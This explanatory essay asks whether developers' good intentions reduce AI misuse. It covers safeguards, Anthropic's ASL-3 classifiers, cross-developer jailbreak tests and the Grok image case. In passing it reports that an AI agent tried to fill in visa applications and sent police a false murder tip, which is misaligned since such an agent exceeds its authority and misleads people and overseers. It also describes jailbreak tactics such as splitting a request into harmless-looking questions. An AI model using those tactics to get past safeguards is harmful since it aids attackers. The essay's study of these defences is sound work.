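# Whether developers' good intentions can reduce the misuse of AI under commercial pressure

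## What does it mean to say that well-meaning developers reduce misuse?

AI developers offer their models to the public, usually through a chatbot or a programming tool. A model that can explain chemistry to a student or find faults in a programmer's code can also help someone make a poison or break into a bank. Developers have some influence over this misuse through safeguards, which include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who their users are, banning some of them, and keeping a model off the market. Several leading developers also say that they exist to benefit society, and some people conclude from this that AI will be misused less than if companies interested only in profit had built it.

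Critics have two main replies. One is that commercial pressure overrides motives, because safeguards take money and time and drive away customers, so a company that adopts them may fall behind one that does not. The other is that a careful company controls only its own models, so an attacker it refuses to help may get the same help from a less careful developer.

The dispute is about whether there is less misuse than there would be if the same companies did only what the law required and what was profitable. A company can sincerely believe in its mission and still make no difference in this sense, so neither reply requires anyone to doubt the developers' sincerity.

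### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates it from malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause. It attributes malicious use to intent, organisational failures to accidents, and "rogue" AIs to the technology itself, and it adds a structural cause, the AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to deploy systems before they are safe.

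Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate misuse in biology with an invented story. A startup shares a model for biological engineering with approved researchers, and within weeks the full model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group that has tried for years to engineer a lethal virus, and failed for lack of expertise, gets that expertise from the leaked model. It would have been an accident if the startup's own scientists had let a virus escape from their laboratory, and loss of control if an AI system had ordered the virus's parts in pursuit of its own goal.

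The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports a real case of cyberattack, in which a group called CyberCartel used a network of AI agents against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. The agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, ran on models from at least three companies: Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

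The public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 5 reports for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The AI ran the attack alone or semi-autonomously in 79 of the 2026 reports and in none of the 2024 reports. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers who now mostly supervise their AI agents. The tracker counts published reports, so some of the growth may come from closer attention. Only 119 of its 289 entries identify the model, which makes it hard to credit or blame any particular developer.

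Most of these attacks are far from catastrophic. Catastrophic misuse is misuse that could cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, and the first reason to worry about it is that a few people want to cause such harm. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to bring about the end of the world by releasing a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people.

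### How a model reaches its users

What a developer can do about misuse depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run. Many companies keep the weights private and sell access through an app or an interface that other software can call. Every request then passes through a system the developer controls, so the developer can refuse it, log it, ban the account, or change the model for all users at once.

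Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on a private computer and modify it. Bengio and colleagues stress that releasing the weights is irreversible. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters casual troublemakers, but determined users can find another copy or keep their own. They can also remove the trained refusals with fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples they choose, and the developer will never see what they ask the model afterwards. A well-meaning developer can therefore reduce misuse only through what it does before release, when it chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish it at all.

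A developer may release a model's weights openly because it wants to benefit society. Open weights let poorer laboratories study and adapt models they couldn't afford to train, and let hospitals or law firms keep sensitive data on their own machines. But good motives can raise the risk of misuse as well as lower it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that releases a biological model in the hope of saving lives. If many teams hold similar models and only one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, that team's release decides the outcome for everyone.

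Weights can also be stolen, and a thief has no reason to keep any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

### Three things that people call goodwill

The claim that a developer "means well" may refer to the private motives of its founders and staff, the company's stated mission, or what it does when doing the right thing is expensive. These can differ, since a company may ignore its sincere employees or make ordinary business decisions despite a fine mission statement. Because the developer's behaviour is what matters for misuse, goodwill here means its willingness to sacrifice some of its own interests to prevent harm to others when the law doesn't require it and the market doesn't reward it.

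Costly behaviour is also the only one of the three that outsiders can observe directly. Motives are private, and a company that wants customers, recruits and lenient regulators has a strong reason to claim good ones. Political scientists recognise the same problem in diplomacy. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a person cannot credibly reveal private information when others know she would gain by misrepresenting it. Outsiders can see that a company has published a mission statement, but not whether it is sincere. The statement may still have effects. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats developers' signals as shaping the sector through how a community uses them, apart from their literal meaning. For example, a mission can attract idealistic engineers even if the board adopted it for publicity.

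The usual remedy is to look for statements and actions that cost something. A 2023 brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as one for which the sender pays a price, in money, reputation or political standing, if it backs down. The brief distinguishes four kinds:

- tying hands: a public commitment, for example to test models before release;
- sunk costs: money spent at the start, for example on testing facilities;
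- instalment costs: a burden that continues, such as lasting verification of AI systems;
- reducible costs: spending that the company may later recover, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

These are not all equally good evidence of goodwill. A company that expects to earn its money back may just be investing. Once breaking a promise would hurt the company, keeping it is partly self-interest, and any goodwill lay in the decision to make it.

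Even when a developer's behaviour is costly, outsiders see only the act and some of its cost, and can only infer that profit does not explain it. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it had decided not to offer to the public because of the model's skill at cyberattack. It gave access to selected technology partners instead, so that defenders could prepare first. The company gave up sales by doing this, which makes the decision a good candidate for an act of goodwill, but it also gained publicity and may have avoided a ruinous scandal. A limited release by OpenAI a few months later looks similar from outside, but it reportedly came at the request of the US government, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*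 (2026). If so, it is weak evidence about what OpenAI would have done unprompted.

### The four links

For a developer's goodwill to prevent harm, four things have to be true:

1. The motive changes a decision.
2. The decision produces a safeguard.
3. The safeguard stops some attackers.
4. Those attackers do not succeed elsewhere.

Suppose a man with some laboratory training and a grievance asks a company's model how to make a known pathogen spread more easily. The model's response depends on a decision the company's managers made six months earlier, when they had to choose between launching on schedule and waiting three weeks for a filter on dangerous biology questions. They waited, although no law required the filter and it was going to annoy some paying biologists. Their good intentions could have reduced misuse only if managers who cared only about profit would have launched on schedule.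 If fear of a scandal would have made those managers wait too, the good intentions changed nothing, however sincere they were.

The engineers now have to build something that works. A decision like this can easily produce only a policy document, or a filter that the sales team persuades someone to loosen after the first complaints. Suppose the company installs the filter and keeps it in place. The man sends his request and gets a refusal. He rephrases the request, then splits it into smaller questions that look harmless, which Bengio and colleagues say still sometimes works. Suppose the trick fails this time, and he gives up on the company's model.

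Someone whom a filter stops from getting help with a pathogen may try a rival's service, or download an open-weight model from which somebody has already removed the refusals. If one of these gives him what he needs, the filter has only delayed him by an afternoon. It has prevented harm only if the alternatives are too weak, he loses patience, or someone notices him in the meantime. The filter also makes no difference if he could never have done the laboratory work, even with perfect instructions. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much such material barriers still hold people back.

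The links multiply. Write *d* for the chance that goodwill changes the decision, *s* for the chance that a changed decision yields a working safeguard, *b* for the share of attackers whom the safeguard blocks, and *n* for the share of blocked attackers who do not succeed elsewhere. The share of successful attacks that goodwill prevents, among attackers who start with that company's model and would otherwise have succeeded, is

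*d × s × b × n*.

If each of the four factors is one half, for example, the product is one sixteenth, or about 6%. If any factor is zero, the product is zero. The objection about commercial pressure is mainly a claim that *d* is small, and the objection about less careful developers is a claim that *n* is small. Someone can accept either objection and still agree with everything else in the argument.

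A 6% reduction can still matter with pathogens, even though one success may be enough for a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one, and they cite an estimate of 30,000 such people today. On that assumption, cutting the number by some percentage cuts the risk by the same percentage. However, the formula includes only the harm that safeguards prevent, and a well-meaning company may also cause harm, for instance by spurring its rivals to build dangerous models sooner.

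### Who relies on the claim, and who rejects it

That possible harm is central to the best-known defence of careful developers. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds models at or near the highest capability of the day), argued that some of the worst safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Safety research therefore needs an organisation that both has such models and gives priority to safety. The company conceded that this involves "a difficult trade-off", because research meant to make AI safe might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. As an example, it said that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

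Most of this argument concerns AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Intentional misuse comes up mainly as one of the problems that would remain if those systems turned out to be easy to control. Applying the argument to misuse requires a further premise, such as that whoever reaches a dangerous capability first can decide who gets access to it first. Anthropic acted on something like that premise with Mythos Preview, when it gave defenders a head start before less committed developers caught up. The usefulness of the head start depends on its length. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

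The philosopher Tim Juvshik argued in 2023 that good intentions will not be enough. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months, and he thought the pause would face a free-rider problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, this arises when each member of a group benefits mainly from what the others contribute, gives up more by contributing than they gain from it, and has little effect on what the others choose. Each may then have an incentive to leave the work to others. Juvshik's example is a subway that everyone wants and nobody wants to pay for. If some AI companies paused, the rest would have a financial interest in carrying on, and they would still share in the benefits of safer AI. He concluded that only enforceable international rules would work, with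 heavy fines and the power to shut experiments down.

The argument explains well why goodwill is likely to be scarce. It is less clear that goodwill achieves nothing where it exists, since goodwill is the willingness to contribute against one's own interest. The argument also assumes that one developer's choice does not influence the others, which is doubtful in an industry with only a handful of frontier developers, who watch each other closely. In one respect, however, goodwill may achieve less against misuse than it does on the subway. An honest passenger's fare still pays for a little of the service, whatever other passengers do, but a developer's refusal may prevent no misuse if the attacker needs only one helper and can find another.

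Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize competition itself. They argue that rigorous safety procedures slow companies down, so ethically minded developers who hold back give unscrupulous ones an advantage, and even those who want to take care are likely to be "swept along by competitive pressures". They quote an internal email in which a Microsoft executive wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. They also cite older disasters. Ford rushed the Pinto through design and into production, and its fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people. In both cases the product was defective, and the dead included people who had paid to use it. Victims of misuse, by contrast, are usually strangers to the developer, and the attacker may be a satisfied customer, so a company has, if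 anything, less commercial reason to protect the victims.

Competition can also lead to misuse indirectly. A company that is short of money spends less on information security, its model leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. This can happen without anyone at the company making a decision about misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some measures that any company can take if it is willing to pay for them, such as screening customers before giving them access to dangerous capabilities. But they also want developers to be legally liable for the damage their systems cause, which would give even a company with no goodwill a reason to take care.

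## What can a willing developer do to prevent misuse, and how well does it work?

A developer that has decided to spend money on preventing misuse can act at several stages, from choosing the training data to monitoring how people use the finished model. The effectiveness and cost of its safeguards at each stage affect two factors in the formula above: *s*, the chance that a decision leads to a working safeguard, and *b*, the share of attackers that safeguard blocks.

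### Training data and trained refusals

A model learns its biology and chemistry from the text it trains on, so a developer can try to filter out the most dangerous text before training, such as papers on how to make a virus spread more easily. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried this on small models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training and did little harm to the models' other abilities. The filtered models still lacked most of this dangerous knowledge after the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats.

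The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, so filtering does less against someone who already has the right documents. It also has a commercial drawback, because vaccine developers need some of the same knowledge as an attacker, and a company that has left it out of the training data can't easily restore it for them. Filtering is hardly an option against cyberattacks, because a model that can find and repair software faults has most of the skills an attacker wants.

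Developers also train their models to refuse. After a model has learned from the bulk of its data, the developer trains it further on examples of requests and good responses, until it usually helps with ordinary questions and declines harmful ones. Refusals add little expense, since no second system has to run. Their main drawback is that the model also turns down some toxicologists and security testers who have good reasons to ask. A test that counted only refusals would give a perfect score to a useless model that refused everything. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

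Training a model to refuse harmful requests is weak protection on its own. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful questions in a field, so an attacker can reuse it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that many highly effective universal jailbreaks were publicly known for most models that lacked further protection. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model, 98–100% of the time in every dangerous field it tested.

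### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads a conversation as it happens and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. The developer chooses the threshold, and a stricter setting blocks more attackers but also more legitimate users, such as students.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company builds its classifiers. Anthropic first writes a set of rules, called a constitution, that sorts uses of the model into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that may be legitimate but come close to weapons work. A language model then generates artificial conversations of each sort, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. Under one such constitution, its model Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with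 synthesising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly.

An attacker now needs a single prompt that gets past both the model and the classifier and still produces a useful answer, which is much harder. According to Anthropic, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Those rates are for a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can drop what fails and concentrate on what works, so the difference between the rates doesn't measure *b*. Classifiers also don't prevent misuse of an open-weight model that someone runs on a private computer.

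### Vetting customers and watching for abuse

Some customers legitimately need answers that a classifier blocks, so Anthropic lets approved organisations use its models without some of the classifiers. It accepts only organisations it already has a relationship with, and it checks that they are legitimate, have basic security measures and have followed its usage policy. It continues to monitor them and can turn the classifiers back on.

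Manual checks like these take staff time for every applicant, so a company can't apply them to millions of ordinary users. They also favour established laboratories over a two-person startup with an equally good reason for access. The system fails if staff approve an impostor or somebody steals an approved customer's access key. Anthropic identified both risks but thought them unlikely, partly because it hires outside firms to look for leaked keys.

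Monitoring catches some of what the other measures miss. A classifier that works in real time has to be fast and use little compute, because a customer is waiting. A monitor that reads stored conversations afterwards can be slower and more accurate. It can uncover new jailbreaks, show how often the other safeguards fail, and give the company grounds to ban an account. But the user already has the answer by the time the monitor finds a problem. The company also has to store customers' conversations, which some of them will dislike.

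Companies' reports on banned accounts show that monitoring can help stop misuse but may catch it late. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September, spent ten days mapping it, banned the accounts and warned the victims. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets. Anthropic may have prevented further break-ins, but the number is unknown.

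Such reports provide little evidence about *b*, because a company can count only the attackers it catches and decides which cases to publish. A long list of bans may mean that its monitoring is good or that many criminals use its product. CyberCartel used Anthropic's models, among others, to attack Latin American banks, so a company that monitors its users can still miss serious abuse, at least for a time.

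### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

The best-documented set of safeguards is Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which the company activated in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out. No law required them, which suggests goodwill, although Anthropic had promised in its own safety framework to adopt them once a model became dangerous enough, and breaking that promise would have been embarrassing.

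Anthropic aimed the protections narrowly at people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, who want to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It assumed that they would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic stated that the measures did not aim to hide single facts that anyone can look up, or to stop other kinds of misuse, so they were not meant to prevent ransomware or fraud.

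Within that target, Anthropic combined trained refusals, classifiers and later monitoring with a search for flaws in these defenses. It pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to find one, the top payment comes to $520 an hour, which the company hopes will make reporting a flaw more attractive than selling it. After each report, a language model generates many variations on the attack, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on them. In Anthropic's test of this method, training on the earlier half of a collection of attacks cut the later half's success rate from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days.

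#### How well they resist attack

The main evidence comes from a public challenge in which Anthropic asked people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, four got answers to all eight. The company estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. On seven of the eight questions, their answers contained less of the important detail than an unprotected model's. This comparison may understate what the jailbreaks could do, since the testers moved on once an answer was good enough to pass.

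The classifiers that Anthropic was preparing for release blocked 99.7% of 10,000 test cases, made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also stopped 98.3% of the successful attacks that outside testers had produced against an early system. But Anthropic used larger classifiers in the public challenge than in the product, and allowed them to block more harmless requests. The company acknowledged that the product might be easier to break.

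Anthropic did not expect to keep every attacker out. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would exist on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. Safeguards that meet this prediction would still hinder an attacker who needs help for months, if that attacker loses access on most days. The protection is weaker if one successful session is enough to write a plan that the attacker can carry out alone, and Anthropic said it could not be confident how likely this was.

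#### What they cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A company that spends $100 million a year on computing to answer customers would pay nearly $24 million more. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This version was an improvement on a prototype that, as Anthropic admitted, had resisted thousands of hours of attack but refused many harmless requests.

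The computation needed then fell sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. First, a single classifier that reads questions and answers together replaced the two that had judged them separately. Second, a classifier that needs less computation screened conversations first, so that the more demanding one had to read only suspicious ones. Third, a probe replaced the screening classifier. The probe is a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced internally while composing an answer. It adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic on for a closer look.

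| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic, compared with 23.7% at the start. The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate, but with such small numbers luck may account for part of the difference. Anthropic also advertised an 87% fall in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, measured against the early version from 2025. The older system in the table had a rate of only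 0.073%, so most of the fall came before these three changes.

Refusals fall mostly on biologists, because they are most of the people who ask about pathogens. Hardly any customer would notice a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, if the refusals were spread evenly. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop new jailbreaks, the share of harmless questions it blocked on a set of graduate-level biology problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company expected to lower this rate with better training examples. Until it does, most of the wrongly refused requests will come from a small group of paying customers whose work might protect the public from disease.

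Anthropic (2026) concluded that it had been able to introduce the ASL-3 protections on its own and "at reasonable costs", and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to maintaining or improving them. It was less optimistic about the stronger safeguards that more capable models may need, and thought no company could manage some of them alone. Competition is therefore a weak excuse for leaving out classifiers like these, now that they use around 1% of computing. It was a better excuse in early 2025, when they used nearly a quarter.

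### Tests that compare developers

Nearly all of those figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in good results. UK AISI has tested models from several companies since November 2023 and published its findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, but the time they needed to find one that broke the safeguards against biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

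This comparison covers only two models, and the older one was so easy to break that almost any serious effort would have made the newer one take many times longer. A patient expert could still break the better model within a working week. But few would-be poisoners are experts at jailbreaking, and a safeguard that takes an expert 7 hours to break may stop an amateur altogether.

Davies found little sign that newer models resist attack better simply because they are more intelligent. Scores on general ability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he attributed the gains to engineering investment. Companies also invested unevenly across types of harm. In one comparison, his team needed 5 hours to unlock biological misuse and 10 minutes to unlock other harmful content. Developers evidently get better protection where they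 try harder, which is the main thing the second link in the argument requires.

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the most detailed comparison of companies, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team built 1,500 different jailbreaks from a shared set of techniques, 1,000 by combining techniques at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. It tested the jailbreaks on the leading models of four companies, using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried each jailbreak on a few requests and dropped those that failed. It called a jailbreak universal if it finally succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

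| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | From 500 expert-guided attempts | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's jailbreaks worked on Grok, and none worked on the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An automated grader judged the answers. People checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it had wrongly counted a failed attack as a success 2.3% of the time but had missed 23.6% of the real successes. The true totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably higher, and the zeros for OpenAI and Anthropic are slightly less certain. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and such attacks are often stronger. Anthropic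 may also have had an advantage. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for attacking earlier versions of their classifiers, so the company may already have fixed the kinds of weaknesses that FAR.AI looks for.

Grok's weakness varied by field. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the previous version, Grok 4.3, but found none in Grok 4.5. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 was as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker. Even the developer with the worst result had apparently fixed the weakness that could lead to the worst catastrophe, whether from concern for the public, fear of the consequences or outside pressure.

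Tests from late 2026 show smaller differences. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, single attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%. In a public contest Gray Swan held in November 2026, success rates across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for another OpenAI model to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

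Rates per attempt can make a safeguard seem stronger than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, someone seeking help with biological weapons would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 24 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. A determined person could make that many attempts quickly. But each success yields only one answer, and someone building a weapon needs many. Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice and close the account, so monitoring can make a filter that lets 3% of attempts through much more effective.

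The gap between American and Chinese developers appears larger. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Department of Commerce, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The department wants American AI to win customers abroad, so CAISI's choice of test deserves some caution, but FAR.AI's later result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is consistent with CAISI's finding.

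These tests are strong evidence that safeguards have some effect and that some companies do better than others, but they don't explain why some companies try harder. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to large businesses that may demand secure products, and a company with no concern for the public might build the same classifiers to satisfy those customers.

### The Grok image case

Image generators allow a comparison between developers on a less catastrophic kind of misuse. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok, which can reply to posts there, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI had been advertising a "spicy" mode for its image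 and video tool since the previous summer, whereas Google and OpenAI, which also offered capable image editors at the time, prohibited sexual images of people who had not consented. Nobody reported misuse on the same scale from their products.

The rules don't explain the whole difference. Some of it reflects how xAI distributed its tool, and some may reflect only what researchers could see. Grok posted its pictures as public replies, where other users saw them and copied the idea. ChatGPT and Gemini delivered theirs in private conversations, where outsiders can't count them, but *WIRED* had reported in December that people were using both chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis.

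xAI's next steps are better evidence. In January, with regulators in several countries investigating, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The company did this within a couple of weeks, so a lack of technical means can hardly explain why it had not done so before the launch. A more careful developer could have blocked these edits from the start and spared many of the victims. However, xAI acted only under pressure from governments and the public, so its change of course is not evidence that good intentions reduce misuse.

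### Willingness and competence

Safeguards can have vulnerabilities even when a developer has worked hard on them. OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the companies that had invested most, yet when UK AISI tested their biological safeguards with their cooperation, it found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Participants in Anthropic's own bounty programme failed to find a universal jailbreak for the version of its classifiers with a first stage that uses little compute. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have thought that version safer than it was.

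A company can also misjudge the danger itself. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with real people would be more informative, but they take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive. A company with good intentions can adopt a safeguard before it knows whether it needs one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but it can still fail to anticipate an attack.

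Developers have less reason to plead ignorance when a flaw is already public. The jailbreak that FAR.AI used against DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been available since the previous model and worked on the new one unchanged. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI likewise argued that every weakness it had found in Grok and Gemini belonged to a known class, against which other companies were already using published defences. It called security "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is a little too strong, since FAR.AI also said that the best safeguards had taken more than a year of steady investment. A small developer may lack the staff to copy them quickly, though Google hardly has that excuse.

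A developer can also improve other companies' safeguards by publishing its defences. Anthropic described its classifiers in enough detail for competitors to build their own, and says that some have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. Copying a finished method avoids much of the research cost, so a company needs less goodwill to adopt a defence than to develop one.

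## When does profit favour preventing misuse, and when does it oppose it?

A company with no goodwill would still prevent some misuse, because some misuse costs it money. Goodwill makes a difference only when it leads the company to prevent more than that. The factor *d*, the chance that goodwill changes a decision, therefore depends on how much misuse the company would prevent for profit alone. Rivals complicate the answer, so it helps to consider a single company first.

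In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, named three things that push a company to make its products safe: the market, liability law and regulation. They thought these pressures were weaker for AI than for other industries. Many recent examples come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company must file this form with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, and must explain in it what could cost investors money.

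### Why prevention can pay

Customers who can tell how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, or refuse to buy it. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want strangers to talk the chatbot into revealing account details, and preventing this may also make the chatbot harder to misuse in other ways. Business customers also want protection if something goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that developers can hardly sell to large companies without general liability and cyber insurance. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit.

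Customers mostly pay for their own safety. A bank has no particular reason to pay for a filter on questions about pathogens. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. The fault endangered pedestrians as well as the drivers who had chosen the cars. Harm to people outside a transaction is an example of an externality, and sellers have no financial reason to take it into account unless something forces them to. Most harm from misuse falls on such people. Even customers who do care about strangers can't easily judge an AI system's safety, any more than airline passengers can inspect the software that flies the plane.

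Reputation can make a company care about people who aren't its customers. xAI restricted Grok's image editing after a public outcry, though most of the people in the pictures had presumably never paid xAI anything. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately rehearsed how to handle the backlash if AI causes a catastrophe. But the public can only punish a company it can identify. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Most entries in the public tracker of AI hacking incidents don't name the model, so they don't damage any developer's reputation.

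Lawsuits can also be expensive. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and Sellers reports that its insurance did not cover all of it. Victims of misuse would usually have a harder case to win. Bengio and colleagues describe how responsibility for an AI system is divided among the company that trained the model, the one that built an application on it, the one that deployed it and the user. Much of the evidence about how carefully the developer managed the risk is private. The developer can also argue that the criminal caused the harm.

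Companies may also take care because they fear new regulation. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its AI agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose any similar incidents at once. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on them. The administration's earlier requests had been voluntary, but it had strongly implied that companies that refused would face restrictions on releasing their products. Although these incidents were not misuse, a company that has seen this reaction has a reason to prevent misuse as well.

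Insurers can reward care by charging careful companies less. Sellers reports that the cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers is rising, which gives them a reason to ask what worries the insurers.

### What prevention costs

Safeguards use computing power, though Anthropic's classifiers now add only about 1%. The other costs are harder to engineer away.

Preventing misuse can reduce profit by delaying a product's release. Askell and colleagues explain that the first company to offer a new technology may win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and may hire scarce experts before its rivals do. They add that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, so a delay may cost less than managers fear. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), however,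 Anthropic told investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships.

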